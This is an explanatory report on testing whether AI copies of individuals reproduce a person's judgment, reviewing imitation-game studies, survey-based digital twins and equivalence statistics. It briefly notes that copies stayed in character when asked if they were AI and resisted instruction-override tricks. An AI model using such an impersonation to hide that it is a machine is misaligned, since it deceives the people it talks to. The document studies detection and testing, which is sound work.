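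Another copy said its first expensive purchase had been a 4K camera. The participant couldn't remember their friend ever being interested in photography but still gave the chat a 6. Shi and colleagues treat the camera as a factual error. People don't know everything about their friends, so they can easily mistake a false statement for a fact they hadn't heard before. One of Ruth's colleagues might accept an uncharacteristic defence of big consortia for the same reason, especially if the copy phrased it as bluntly as she would.

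The fine-tuned copies also changed the subject abruptly, and sometimes changed their opinion mid-chat. Shi and colleagues think this is because real messages often respond to events outside the conversation. A model that learns from the messages alone may learn to change direction without a reason.

### Questions that exposed the copies

Participants who asked about current events consistently identified the copies. In a chat about watching football with friends, for example, a question about the recent Super Bowl half-time show was enough. Questions about where the person was at that moment, or what it was like there, also worked. Shi and colleagues explain that the models had no access to recent news or to the person's surroundings. Asking "Are you AI?" did not work, because the copies stayed in character. Most well-known tricks for making a model ignore its instructions also failed.

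These questions are useful to someone who receives a suspicious message, but they are a poor test of a copy's quality. A copy with web search could describe the half-time show without being any closer to the target's judgment. Ruth's copy could decide every proposal as she would and still fail to report that it was raining outside her office.

### Why frequent texting helped more than closeness

Before the chats, participants said how close they were to the target, how often the two of them texted, and how familiar they were with AI chatbots. Texting frequency and familiarity with chatbots significantly predicted how well participants told the copies from the real person, but closeness did not. Even siblings and good friends struggled if they rarely texted the target.

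This makes sense if the participants relied mainly on how the target writes messages. A brother who sees someone every Sunday may know their character well without knowing whether they use full stops in messages. Experience with AI probably helped participants spot machine-like habits, as it had helped the best judges of AI-written articles.

Shi and colleagues did not show that closeness is useless, since most participants were computer science students in their early twenties and some targets had only two judges. But their result is a reason for the foundation not to choose judges by how fond they are of Ruth or how long they have known her. To test the copy's emails, the foundation should ask people who exchange emails with her. For a test of the copy's judgment, the equivalent would be people who have often heard her argue for a verdict, though nobody has yet tested whether they do better.

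*The Recognizability of Individual Creative Styles Within and Across Domains* (2013) also suggests that familiarity with someone's writing helps people recognize it. Creative-writing students identified which classmate had written an unfamiliar passage more often than chance. They could do the same with famous writers, whom they presumably knew only from their books.

### A game with three players

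Wellyanto and colleagues' Personal Imitation Game includes a human impersonator, which the other tests of AI copies lack. An interrogator chats with two players in a shared chat room. One is the target, who behaves naturally, and the other pretends to be the target. All three know one another. The interrogator has up to ten minutes to decide which player is the target.

The researchers gave the players a topic, because otherwise an interrogator could end the game by asking, "What did I give you for your last birthday?" In each round, the players planned how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, stop a runaway train or defuse a bomb in a museum. Players who asked personal questions unrelated to the topic risked losing the prize money.

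Wellyanto and colleagues first ran the game without any AI. Ten groups of three friends played three rounds each, with each friend acting as interrogator once. The interrogators found the target in 17 of 30 rounds, just over half. When they were wrong, they still put their chance of being right at 72 per cent on average, compared with 86 per cent when they were right.

People may have failed so often to recognise a friend because the impersonator was a friend too, and could read the target's messages as they appeared and imitate them.

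### The copy against the author and his friends

The researchers then built a copy of the paper's lead author. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, the author's scores on a personality test, his description of his own writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, the system also retrieved relevant passages from an archive of 434,085 messages he sent or received over about ten years.

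Ten pairs of the author's friends played against the copy. They had known him for 2 to 13 years, and nobody told them that one of the players was a machine. Each pair played three rounds.

1. One friend was the interrogator and the other pretended to be the author. The copy took the author's place. The interrogator chose the copy over the human friend in 7 of 10 games.
2. The author questioned his two friends, one of whom was imitating the other. This round served to maintain the deception. He found the right friend in 5 of 10 games.
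3. Each friend separately questioned the author and the copy. They chose the author in 13 of 20 games and the copy in the other 7.

The first round compares two imitations, the copy and a friend of the author, because the author wasn't there. If the result held up in a larger study, the copy would be a better mimic than the friend, but it might still be less convincing than the author himself, which the third round tests. All these numbers are too small to rule out guessing, and Wellyanto and colleagues present the order (author first, copy second, friend third) as a hypothesis.

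The copy's results in the first and third rounds are also hard to compare, because by the third round the topic had changed, both friends had read the copy's messages, and one of them had spent a round imitating the author. The author was answering two chats at once, which may have made him slower or less like himself, while a separate instance of the copy handled each chat.

The participants in IMPersona knew that they were looking for a machine, but the friends in the Personal Imitation Game thought that both players were people, so they had more reason to look for signs of the author himself. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected it, though the question may have prompted some of them to say so.

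The foundation could mix in imitations by other reviewers so that Ruth's colleagues don't simply look for the machine. At the start, it could tell them only that some of the answers are not hers and that any imitation might come from a person or a machine. Unlike Wellyanto and colleagues, it would not have to mislead anyone about the presence of AI.

### What the players paid attention to

After each game, the researchers asked the players how they had recognised the target, how they had imitated the target, and how they had tried to prove that they were the target. From the answers in the all-human games, Wellyanto and colleagues identified 12 kinds of signal. Most groups used four of them:

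- word choice, including the length of sentences
- habits at the level of single characters, such as typos, unusual spellings and emojis
- conscientiousness, for example how organised and diligent someone seemed
- extraversion, or how sociable someone seemed.

The players rarely mentioned values, preferences, the speed of replies, signs of anxiety, or facts such as age and cultural background.

If people recognise their friends mainly by such signals, a copy could pass the game without sharing any of the target's values. But the topics probably affected what players noticed. Nearly everyone agrees that a baby elephant should be brought down safely, so discussing it would seldom reveal a difference in values. A discussion of whether to fund a risky trial in a poor country would give Ruth's colleagues better evidence of whether a copy shares her values.

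The interviews are also limited as evidence because people don't always know what influenced them, as the research on experts' judgment policies found. A typo is also easier to point to in a transcript than a way of thinking. Wellyanto and colleagues did not check whether players who used a particular signal were right more often, so values might be a rare but very reliable clue.

### How the copy gave itself away

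The copy of the author had learned his habits but used them too much. Friends noticed too many emojis, and one noticed three messages in the same format that began with "Yo bruh". Another said the author usually says "let's gooooo" at the end of a conversation, but the copy said it near the beginning. Counting words would not reveal this last mistake, because only the timing was wrong.

Other mistakes were closer to failures of judgment. One friend thought the copy sounded like the author but said he would have been "more proactive". Another, who had called the other player incompetent and got no response, said the author "would've pushed back". The copy also gave vague answers to direct questions and tended to summarise what everyone had said.

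The lack of disagreement matters most for a copy of a reviewer. Ruth's colleagues value her partly because she doesn't give in when a famous applicant's supporter raises his voice. A copy might reach the same verdict as Ruth, then abandon it as soon as someone objects. Comparing written reviews wouldn't reveal this, because nobody argues with the copy before it writes one.

It is unclear how much of the problem came from the model and how much from its instructions. The prompt included an instruction to stay on topic, which Wellyanto and colleagues think may have discouraged the copy from arguing. But it also included an instruction not to repeat messages, and friends still complained about repetition. A newer model with different instructions might argue more and repeat itself less, so the foundation should test its own copy for these faults instead of assuming that it has them.

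The copy seldom invented facts about the author's life, but it also made little use of the facts it had. When someone mentioned New Orleans, where the author had been to a bachelor party with friends, the author referred to the trip and the copy did not. In another game, the copy mentioned an Egyptian temple at a New York museum unprompted, and a friend wondered whether the author had ever been to the city.

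Five of the seven friends who chose the copy over the author said they relied on writing style, and four mentioned personality. Style therefore helped the copy in some games and exposed it in others. The foundation should ask each colleague why they chose as they did and which message decided it.

### Are the closest people the best judges?

Wellyanto and colleagues write that "the most discerning judges are the ones closest to the person", but their data neither support nor refute this. In the all-human games, players rated the intensity of their relationships from 1 to 5. The closest group, which averaged 4.5, didn't find the target in any of its three rounds, while the next two groups, which both averaged 4.0, found it in every round.

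One possible explanation is that closeness helps the impersonator as much as the interrogator. The researchers therefore calculated how much closer the impersonator was to the target than the interrogator was. Interrogators tended to do worse when the impersonator was closer, as expected if closeness helps, but the correlation was only −0.27 and could easily be due to chance. In the games with the copy, the correlations between closeness and the interrogator's choice were near zero.

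The claim rests more on other research. Guo and colleagues found that friends recognised a volunteer's real answers when strangers did not. But that study compared friends with strangers, so it does not show that a best friend would do better than an ordinary friend. IMPersona found that closeness made no significant difference.

Research on voices shows a similar contrast between acquaintances and strangers. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated recordings and AI clones of their own voice and a friend's, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. People who knew a voice rated the clone about the same as the recording or lower for trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence. Strangers tended to rate the clone higher. The researchers suggest this is because voice software makes accents more standard, which strangers like. The participants rated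 the voices' traits but did not have to identify which voice was real. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that clones may be less convincing to people who know the speaker well, but none of its listeners knew the speakers.

Psychologists have also studied whether friends are better than strangers at noticing lies, which is relevant because an impersonator is trying to deceive the judge. Morris, Sternglanz and colleagues (2016) review this research in *A Longitudinal Study of the Development of Emotional Deception Detection* and find no clear evidence that friends are better. Friends know how someone normally behaves, so they can notice changes, but they also tend to believe what the person says. In one study of couples, people who were more confident that they could read their partner were more inclined to believe them and less accurate at detecting lies.

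Morris and colleagues followed 45 pairs of new friends. One friend in each pair watched pleasant and unpleasant film clips and either showed their real feelings or faked them on video. The other friend then guessed the true feelings, one month and six months into the friendship. The guesses were more accurate for friends than for strangers, and this advantage grew over time among close friends.

To find out why, the researchers also showed the judges the first set of videos again after six months. If the judges had become better at reading their friends, they should have done better with the old videos too. Most of the improvement appeared only with the new videos, so it came mainly from a change in how the friends expressed themselves.

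These were silent clues such as facial expressions, so the results may not apply to text. But if people communicate differently as a friendship develops, a close friend's advantage depends partly on how the target behaves towards them. Wellyanto and colleagues noticed something similar when they built their copy. An early version that used only the author's family messages was polite and reserved, and one that used only his dating-app messages was aggressively flirtatious.

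A copy of Ruth trained only on her formal reviews might therefore sound wrong to a colleague she usually jokes with, even if it gives the right verdict. The foundation should choose colleagues who know Ruth in the role the copy will take over. It could also check first, as with Ruth herself, whether each colleague can tell her reviews from other reviewers'.

### What a live test of judgment would need

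Live questions can reveal how a verdict depends on the details of a case. Suppose Ruth and the copy both reject a trial led by a big consortium. A colleague then asks each of them whether they would fund it at half the budget. Ruth says yes, because she objected only to the cost. The copy says no, because it has learned that she dislikes consortia. Their answers reveal that they had different reasons for the same written verdict.

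A colleague could also test how Ruth and the copy respond to disagreement by raising a weak objection to the verdict and then a strong one. If Ruth dismisses the weak objection but changes her mind after the strong one, the copy is too agreeable if it yields to both and too stubborn if it yields to neither.

However, letting colleagues ask anything makes the results harder to compare. If one colleague asks searching questions about statistics and another chats about the weather, a copy may pass with the second and fail with the first. The foundation could have every colleague begin with the same five questions and then continue as they like. It could then compare copies fairly on the fixed questions, and the free questions might reveal faults that nobody had anticipated.

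A colleague could also identify Ruth from several clues that have nothing to do with her judgment, most obviously recent news. Ruth may have heard yesterday that an applicant had moved to another university, which the copy could not know unless someone had told it. The foundation should give Ruth and the copy the same documents and ask colleagues to question them only about those documents.

Reply delays are another clue. Shi and colleagues matched each copy's replies to the target's typing speed and added random pauses. The copy in the Personal Imitation Game took about 25 seconds to reply nearly every time, while people's delays varied more, with a median of 26 seconds and an average of 35. None of the friends who suspected an AI mentioned the timing, but it may still have influenced them. In a test of Ruth's judgment, the simplest solution is to show both answers at the same moment.

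Shared memories are harder to deal with. A colleague who asks what Ruth said over lunch in Geneva is testing memory rather than judgment. Ruth would pass and an excellent copy would fail, unless her emails described the lunch, in which case even a bad copy could pass. But the test can't exclude memories altogether, because some of them, such as her failed trial, affect her decisions. Colleagues should be free to ask how the trial bears on the proposal, but not to quiz the other party on its date.

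The real person may also try to prove who they are. Morris and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment in which people recorded a video message telling a friend which of four songs to choose, while misleading any stranger who watched. Most of them included personal details that only the friend would know were false. In the all-human rounds of the Personal Imitation Game, the target shared the prize when the interrogator guessed correctly, so they had a reason to drop similar hints. Ruth could easily do the same with an old joke, so the foundation should ask her to discuss the proposal as she normally would and not reward her for being recognised.

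Even with these precautions, Ruth's colleagues might recognise how she writes. As with the written reviews, someone could restate every answer in plain words, but in a live conversation they would also have to keep any refusal to give way. They should not know which answers are Ruth's, or they might unconsciously improve hers.

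## What the numbers in a blind test can and cannot show

Suppose Ruth's colleagues take a careful blind test and cannot tell her answers from the copy's. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner explain in *Beyond “non-significant” results* that a study may find no difference because no meaningful difference exists, or because the study was too small or its data too variable to detect one. The builder will want to announce that the two are indistinguishable, but only the first explanation would support that claim. In the Personal Imitation Game, friends chose the real author over his copy in 13 of 20 games, and we cannot tell which explanation applies.

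### Thirteen correct out of twenty

If the friends had only been guessing, each game would have been like a coin toss. Twenty tosses can come out in 1,048,576 equally likely ways, and 137,980 of these have 13 or more heads, a probability of 0.13. Seven or fewer heads is just as far from an even split and just as likely, so the probability that guessing alone would give a result at least this far from half is 0.26. This is the p-value of the exact binomial test. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. This result is not significant, so the friends may have been guessing.

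The friends may also have been quite good at recognising the author. They needed at least 15 correct answers for a significant result, and if their true accuracy was 65 per cent, they would have reached that in only about one study in four. Wellyanto and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 43 to 82 per cent, which is the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with the result. At 43 per cent, the friends would pick the copy slightly more often than not, while at 82 per cent it would seldom fool them.

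Fooling a single friend would be even weaker evidence. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) stresses that Turing's test is statistical and needs a jury rather than one judge.

### Testing for sameness

No experiment can show that judges' accuracy is exactly 50 per cent, but it can show that their accuracy is close to 50. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the standard method, which comes from drug research. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. With a margin of 10 points, the researcher tests whether the result would be surprising if the true accuracy were 60 per cent or more, and whether it would be surprising if the true accuracy were 40 per cent or less. If it would be surprising in both cases, the researcher can treat the judges' accuracy as practically equal to chance.

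The number of independent trials this takes is roughly

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 214

The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence to 5 per cent. The 1.282 gives the test 80 per cent power, so judges who are guessing will pass it four times out of five. The 0.25 is the variance of a coin toss, and the 0.10 is the margin. With 214 trials, the judges pass if they are right between 98 and 116 times. With 20 trials no result could pass, because even 10 correct answers would be unsurprising from judges with a true accuracy of 60 per cent.

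A 10-point margin is more lenient than it sounds. If a copy were obvious in one pair out of five and undetectable in the rest, judges would be right in that fifth and, by guessing, in half of the other four-fifths, for a total of 60 per cent. A foundation that wants a stricter margin could choose 5 points, but would then need about 856 trials. It should set the margin before seeing the results, because a builder who picks it afterwards can always find one that the copy passes.

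*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own workings, avoids choosing a margin by reporting the tightest one its data support. The same method gives a margin of about 33 points for the friends' 13 out of 20, so their result rules out only an accuracy above roughly 83 per cent. The study also illustrates the opposite problem, because with its more than 11,000 paired trials, an accuracy of 51 per cent would differ significantly from chance but would hardly matter in practice.

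The margin has to apply in both directions. If colleagues were right only 30 per cent of the time, they would be detecting a clear difference between Ruth and the copy but mistaking which was which, as interrogators usually did when they compared GPT-4.5 with a real person.

### Putting different designs on one scale

Experts picked Daniel Dennett's answer out of five 51 per cent of the time, and the author's friends picked him out of two players 65 per cent of the time. Guessing would produce 20 per cent in the first test and 50 per cent in the second, so the experts beat chance by more, even though their figure is lower. IMPersona has no single accuracy figure to compare with these, because its participants judged one chat partner at a time. They accepted the real person in 70.5 per cent of chats and the best copy in 44.4 per cent.

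Psychologists compare such results with a sensitivity index called d-prime, or *d*′. In the underlying model, each answer gives a judge an impression of how much it sounds like Ruth. These impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for the copy's answers and one, with a higher average, for Ruth's own. *d*′ is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. It is zero when judges cannot tell the answers apart, however many options they have. For this reason, *Measuring visual information gathering in individuals with ultra low vision* used it to combine tasks with two, three and four choices.

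When judges see one answer at a time, they accept any answer whose impression exceeds some personal threshold. If *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the curve below it, then

*d*′ = *z*(share of genuine answers accepted) − *z*(share of the copy's answers accepted)

For IMPersona, *d*′ is 0.54 − (−0.14) = 0.68. The calculation uses both shares because a copy's pass rate depends on how strict the judges are. With the same *d*′, a stricter group that accepted the real person only half the time would have accepted the same copy about 25 per cent of the time instead of 44.

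In a forced choice, the judge picks whichever answer gives the strongest impression, so strictness does not matter. With two options, *d*′ is √2 × *z*(accuracy), which for the author's friends is 1.414 × 0.385 = 0.54. With *M* options, the formula is

accuracy = ∫ φ(*x* − *d*′) Φ(*x*)^(*M*−1) d*x*

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. For each possible impression *x*, the formula multiplies the likelihood that the genuine answer makes that impression by the chance that all the other answers make a weaker one, then adds up the results. No simple rule converts accuracy back to *d*′, but *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice* (Hacker and Ratcliff, 1979) lists the values. With five options and 51 per cent correct, *d*′ is 1.05.

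| Test | Result | *d*′ | Approximate 95% range | Expected accuracy with two options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts choosing Dennett's answer from five | 51% correct | 1.05 | 0.77 to 1.33 | 77% |
| Acquaintances judging one chat partner at a time | Accepted the person in 70.5% of chats and the copy in 44.4% | 0.68 | 0.40 to 0.96 | 68% |
| Friends choosing between the author and his copy | 65% correct | 0.54 | −0.25 to 1.29 | 65% |

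The experts on Dennett thus told real from imitated answers best, although they had the lower percentage correct of the two forced-choice groups. But the table is not enough to rank the copies, because the range for the author's copy is so wide that it covers nearly all of the other two. The tests also used different judges, targets and language models, and only some of the judges knew they were looking for a machine.

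Small details of a test can also change *d*′. The experts did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, with 80 and 76 per cent correct. Schwitzgebel and colleagues later learned that some participants had noticed that Dennett called the two men "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model used surnames or pronouns. Without these two questions, the experts' average falls to 44 per cent and *d*′ falls from 1.05 to 0.84.

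The formulas also rest on assumptions that may be false. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* notes that the two bell curves often differ in width when people judge one item at a time. Ruth's real answers might well vary more than her copy's. The forced-choice formula assumes that the options are independent, but one model wrote all four imitations of Dennett, so an expert could have looked for the answer that differed from the rest. The index is most useful for comparing two copies of the same person, tested with the same judges and questions.

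### Checking that the judges can tell anyone apart

If Ruth's colleagues cannot tell her from the copy, the reason may be that they cannot tell her from anyone. Drug researchers face the same problem when they try to show that a new drug works as well as an old one, because two drugs also look alike if neither works. The FDA, the American medicines regulator, calls a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective one its assay sensitivity. If researchers find a difference, that proves the trial could detect one, but if they find none, they need other evidence that it could have. One solution is to include a placebo, which the old drug should beat.

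A blind test of a copy can include a human impersonator as a control. If Ruth's colleagues can tell the impersonator from her but can't tell the copy from her, that is good evidence that the copy is faithful. Their failure to detect the copy is only weak evidence if they miss the impersonator too.

In The Personal Imitation Game, interrogators found their friend in 17 of 30 rounds when only people played (*p* = 0.58, *d*′ of about 0.24). That result doesn't show that people can recognise a friend in a ten-minute chat about a baby elephant. A different group of friends faced the copy, but they played the same game, so the copy's seven wins in 20 are weak evidence that it was a good likeness.

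However, judges may miss an impersonator because the impersonator is excellent, not because they are poor judges. The foundation therefore also needs the easier comparison suggested for Ruth's own blind test, which uses reviews that other people wrote as themselves.

*The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) included both an easy and a hard comparison. Blind and sighted people described how they cross a street, once truthfully and once pretending to belong to the other group. The researchers expected blind judges to catch sighted people pretending, because sighted people seldom spend much time with blind people. Blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives, so the researchers thought their pretence would succeed. If the same judges catch one group and miss the other, their misses are more likely to reflect good imitation than poor judgment.

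### When the same people judge many times

The figure of 214 is valid only if the trials are independent, as they would be if 214 colleagues each judged one pair of reviews. In practice, a few people judge many pairs, and someone who has noticed one of the copy's habits will keep identifying the copy correctly.

*BEAGLE* (2026) describes a program that imitates students learning to code. Its developers asked 71 people to watch code being written step by step and say whether a real student or an AI had written it. The participants were right in 450 of 852 judgments, or 52.8 per cent. The paper reports a p-value of 0.053 and concludes that people performed near chance. That p-value matches a one-sided test, which looks only for accuracy above 50 per cent. A two-sided test, which also looks for accuracy below 50 per cent, would give a p-value of about 0.11.

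The developers did go on to run an equivalence test. They estimated *d*′ at 0.15, chose a margin of 0.3 on either side of zero, and passed with a p-value of 0.038. But they treated the 852 judgments as independent, although each person made 12. If the answers of any one judge correlate at ρ and each judge gives *m* answers, then

effective number of trials = actual number ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Even a correlation of 0.05 between judgments would make the 852 judgments only as informative as about 550 independent ones. The uncertainty would grow by a quarter, the p-value would rise to about 0.08, and the program would fail the test.

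Repeated items cause the same problem. Schwitzgebel and colleagues averaged each expert's answers before testing them, which accounts for repeated answers from the same judge. But all 25 experts saw the same ten questions and the same 40 imitations, so a clue like "Dave" could help all of them. Adding another 25 experts would make the result for those ten questions more certain, but it wouldn't show how the language model would do on others. Researchers can allow for both kinds of repetition with a mixed model, a statistical method that estimates how much judges and items differ. Arsal and colleagues used mixed models and criticised an earlier imitation game for treating repeated answers as independent.

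Judges may also learn during a test. Shi and colleagues gave participants feedback after every chat, which could have taught them what to look for. Accuracy did not change significantly from round to round, but a test of Ruth's copy can avoid the risk by withholding feedback until the end.

### Selected and edited answers

A builder can make a copy look better by choosing which of its answers to show. Suppose each review by Ruth's copy has a 30 per cent chance of fooling her colleagues. If the builder generates five reviews of every proposal, can tell which are convincing, and shows one of those whenever it can, the copy will fool them 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). The foundation should therefore test the first review the copy produces, unless someone will also choose among several when the copy is in use.

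Schwitzgebel and colleagues avoided this, but they excluded answers more than five words shorter than Dennett's, one that described his views in the third person, and one that might have caused offence. For most questions they discarded at most two answers, but for two of the longer ones they needed 16 and 22 attempts to get four usable answers. A builder should report how many answers were discarded, because a copy that often fails to produce a usable answer has a fault that the judges never see.

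The researchers also removed superficial clues. They standardized the quotation marks and dashes in all the answers, and cut each of the model's answers at the end of the first sentence that brought it to roughly the length of Dennett's. But cutting an answer short can remove its conclusion. For Ruth, it would be better to give the copy a word limit based on the length of her own review.

With enough editing, the test no longer measures the copy's raw output. BEAGLE writes whole blocks of code at once, which no student does, so its developers used another program to split the blocks into small steps that looked like typing. This is reasonable if the question is whether the code and its mistakes resemble a student's, but the result applies to the two programs together.

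### Removing style from both answers

Even if the two reviews match in length and punctuation, colleagues can still use word choice to tell them apart. Most groups in the Personal Imitation Game relied on word choice, and they rarely mentioned values. To find out whether colleagues recognise Ruth's decisions, the foundation has to paraphrase both her review and the copy's, so that only the decision and the reasons for it can identify the copy. If it paraphrased only the copy's review, the editing would reveal which one that was.

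As in Ruth's own blind test, an editor could reduce each review to a verdict and a list of reasons. This time the editor would also include any change to the proposal that would reverse the verdict. The editor should not know who wrote which review. The editor should list the reasons in a fixed order, since Ruth's habit of opening with the weakest point would otherwise identify her, but should mark which reasons were decisive. "The sample is rather small" and "the sample is far too small to learn anything" express different judgments, and paraphrasing both as "small sample" removes part of what the test should measure.

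Ruth should check the paraphrases of her own reviews, because an editor may replace an unusual reason with a more familiar one and make her sound like any other reviewer. A language model doing the editing could easily make the same mistake.

The foundation can test the paraphrasing by showing the pairs to people who have never met Ruth and asking which review came from a machine. If they do clearly better than chance, something other than knowledge of Ruth lets them identify the copy. It may be a leftover habit, such as always listing five reasons, which the editor can fix. It may also be a technical mistake that no competent reviewer would make, which the editor should leave in because it is a real fault in the copy.

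The foundation can again leave out pairs that are identical after paraphrasing, but it should count each as half a correct answer, since colleagues could only have guessed. Suppose 60 per cent of pairs are identical and colleagues are right in 75 per cent of the rest. Their overall accuracy is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 75 = 60 per cent. The foundation should report both accuracy figures, because the overall one doesn't show how often colleagues recognise Ruth when she and the copy differ.

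### A test for Ruth's copy

The foundation could run the test with 20 colleagues who have discussed proposals with Ruth in the past two years. It would choose 120 held-out proposals that divided her fellow reviewers, and the copy would review each one once. Two other people who know Ruth's work, and who would not act as judges, would receive the same archive as the copy. Each would write 20 reviews as they think she would. With two impersonators, the result would depend less on one person's talent.

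An editor paraphrases all the reviews. Each colleague then gets 30 pairs of reviews, each about a different proposal, and says which review in each pair is Ruth's. One is hers, and the other comes from one of three sources.

| Source of the other review | Pairs per colleague | Total judgments | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copy | 18 | 360 | 164 to 196 correct |
| Another reviewer, writing as themselves | 6 | 120 | At least 83 correct |
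| A human impersonator | 6 | 120 | None (used for comparison) |

The test uses 360 judgments of the copy instead of 214 because the judgments are not independent. Each colleague makes 18 of them, and three colleagues judge each pair. If answers by the same colleague correlate at 0.02 and answers about the same pair at 0.1, a rough calculation gives 360 ÷ (1 + 17 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.1), the equivalent of about 234 independent judgments. These correlations are guesses, so the foundation should estimate them in a small trial run and recalculate the required results.

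If only ten colleagues judged 36 such pairs each, the total would still be 360 judgments, but the effective number would fall to about 189. Recruiting more judges therefore helps more than giving each judge more pairs.

Because of the 10-point margin, colleagues must show that they can tell Ruth's work from other reviewers' more than 60 per cent of the time. If they could tell her from another reviewer only 58 per cent of the time, that reviewer would also count as equivalent to her, and so might almost anyone. Showing that their accuracy is above 60 per cent takes about 83 correct answers out of 120. If their true accuracy is 75 per cent, they have roughly a nine in ten chance of getting that many.

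Suppose the colleagues correctly identify Ruth's decision in 187 of the 360 pairs with the copy (52 per cent), 92 of the 120 with another reviewer (77 per cent) and 74 of the 120 with an impersonator (62 per cent). The copy passes, and the colleagues can evidently recognise Ruth's decisions. The copy also seems to imitate her better than the impersonators do, but with this many pairs a gap of 10 points is too small to be sure. If the colleagues had been right in only 66 of the pairs with another reviewer, their result with the copy would be almost no evidence of its accuracy, because they would have shown little ability to recognise Ruth's decisions at all.

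The foundation should also look separately at the pairs in which Ruth and the copy gave opposite verdicts. If colleagues do no better than chance at picking out Ruth's verdict in these pairs, they find both verdicts believable as hers, even though the copy was wrong every time.

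## Comparing a copy with the person's own recorded choices

When Ruth's colleagues find the copy's wrong verdicts believable, the foundation can detect the errors only by checking the verdicts against her held-out choices. Several research teams have run the same kind of check on hundreds or thousands of people, using survey answers, choices about money and reactions to strangers. How good the copies look in these studies depends heavily on what the researchers compare them with.

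### Copies of 1,052 Americans

*LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024; first released as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*) describes copies of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each participant about their life story, family, work and politics. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances), filled in a personality questionnaire and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To make each copy, the researchers put the interview, the survey answers or both in a language model's prompt, leaving out the survey answers the model had to predict.

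The main result has changed between versions. In 2024 the researchers reported a normalised accuracy of 0.85 on the survey for copies built from interviews. In the latest version, copies gave the participant's own answer 72.8 per cent of the time, while participants repeated their own answers 79.5 per cent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of about 0.92. These copies had the survey answers as well as the interview, and they ran on Claude Opus 5.5 instead of GPT-4o. The researchers also dropped 27 survey questions that the interview had covered almost word for word. With the interview alone, the newer copies scored 69.4 per cent, or about 0.87 after normalisation.

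A simple rule makes these figures easier to interpret. Park and colleagues report how often each of several methods matched the participants' answers to the 132 questions that also appeared in two recent rounds of the national survey.

| Source of the answer | Matches with the participant | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, two weeks later | 78.8% | 1.00 |
| Copy with interview and survey answers | 71.8% | 0.91 |
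| Copy with interview only | 68.2% | 0.87 |
| Copy with basic demographic facts | 58.6% | 0.74 |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 57.2% | 0.73 |

A rule that treats everyone alike already has a normalised accuracy of 0.73. The best copies reached 0.91, closing about two-thirds of the gap between that rule and the participants' own consistency. This is a real achievement, but less impressive than it looks from the 0.91 alone.

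On some questions, a high score is no evidence that a copy reproduces the individual's judgment. One survey question is whether a police officer may hit someone who has used obscene language. The earlier GPT-4o copies gave the participant's answer 94 per cent of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 1.00, but the correlation between the copies' answers and the participants' was −0.01. Nearly everyone gives the same answer, and the copies could not identify the few who answered differently.

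The survey also mixes facts with judgments. One participant mentioned having been on disability benefits for 17 years, so a model can work out that this person has no supervisor at work. The researchers had Opus 5.5 check 200 interviews, and it found that participants had stated or implied the answers to 70 per cent of the questions about facts and behaviour, but only 24 per cent of those about social and moral attitudes. A copy of Ruth could likewise raise its score by answering questions about her career, so the foundation should count only her verdicts.

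The participants' own wording had little effect on accuracy. When the researchers replaced each interview with a bullet-point summary, which removed most of that wording, accuracy fell from 69.4 to 68.7 per cent.

### Choices with money at stake

The five games are closer to Ruth's decisions than the survey is. In one, a participant decides how much of a sum of money to share with a stranger. In another, two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other for a larger payment. Park and colleagues converted every choice to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far the copies' choices were from the participants' own.

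Hours of self-description did not help the copies predict what people would do with money. Copies with both the interview and the survey answers missed by 0.29 on average, while copies with only demographic facts missed by 0.27. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21, so there was room for improvement.

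One model did better, with an error of 0.24, after the researchers fine-tuned it on the participants' own responses, but it gave nearly everyone the same answer. A builder who looked only at the average error would have chosen the model that had learned least about how the participants differed.

The copies may have failed because they lacked the right evidence. No participant had said in the interview how they would play such games, and Opus 5.5 found a basis for guessing in only 5.5 per cent of cases. Ruth's archive is considerably more useful than an interview about her life because it contains hundreds of real decisions of the kind the copy has to make.

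### High accuracy with little individuation

Twin-2K-500 is a public collection of more than 500 answers from each of over 2,000 Americans. The questions cover personality, mental ability, economic preferences and common errors of judgment. Twins built from it reached a reported accuracy of 72 per cent on held-out answers, which was 88 per cent of the participants' own retest accuracy. The paper does not compare these twins with twins given only demographic facts.

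Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They registered their plans in advance and invited the participants back for 19 new experiments on subjects such as hiring by algorithm, online privacy and sharing misinformation. The participants' twins, which ran on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions. The table gives the average results for 164 outcomes (161 for accuracy, which was calculated the same way as for the crowd workers' twins).

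| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

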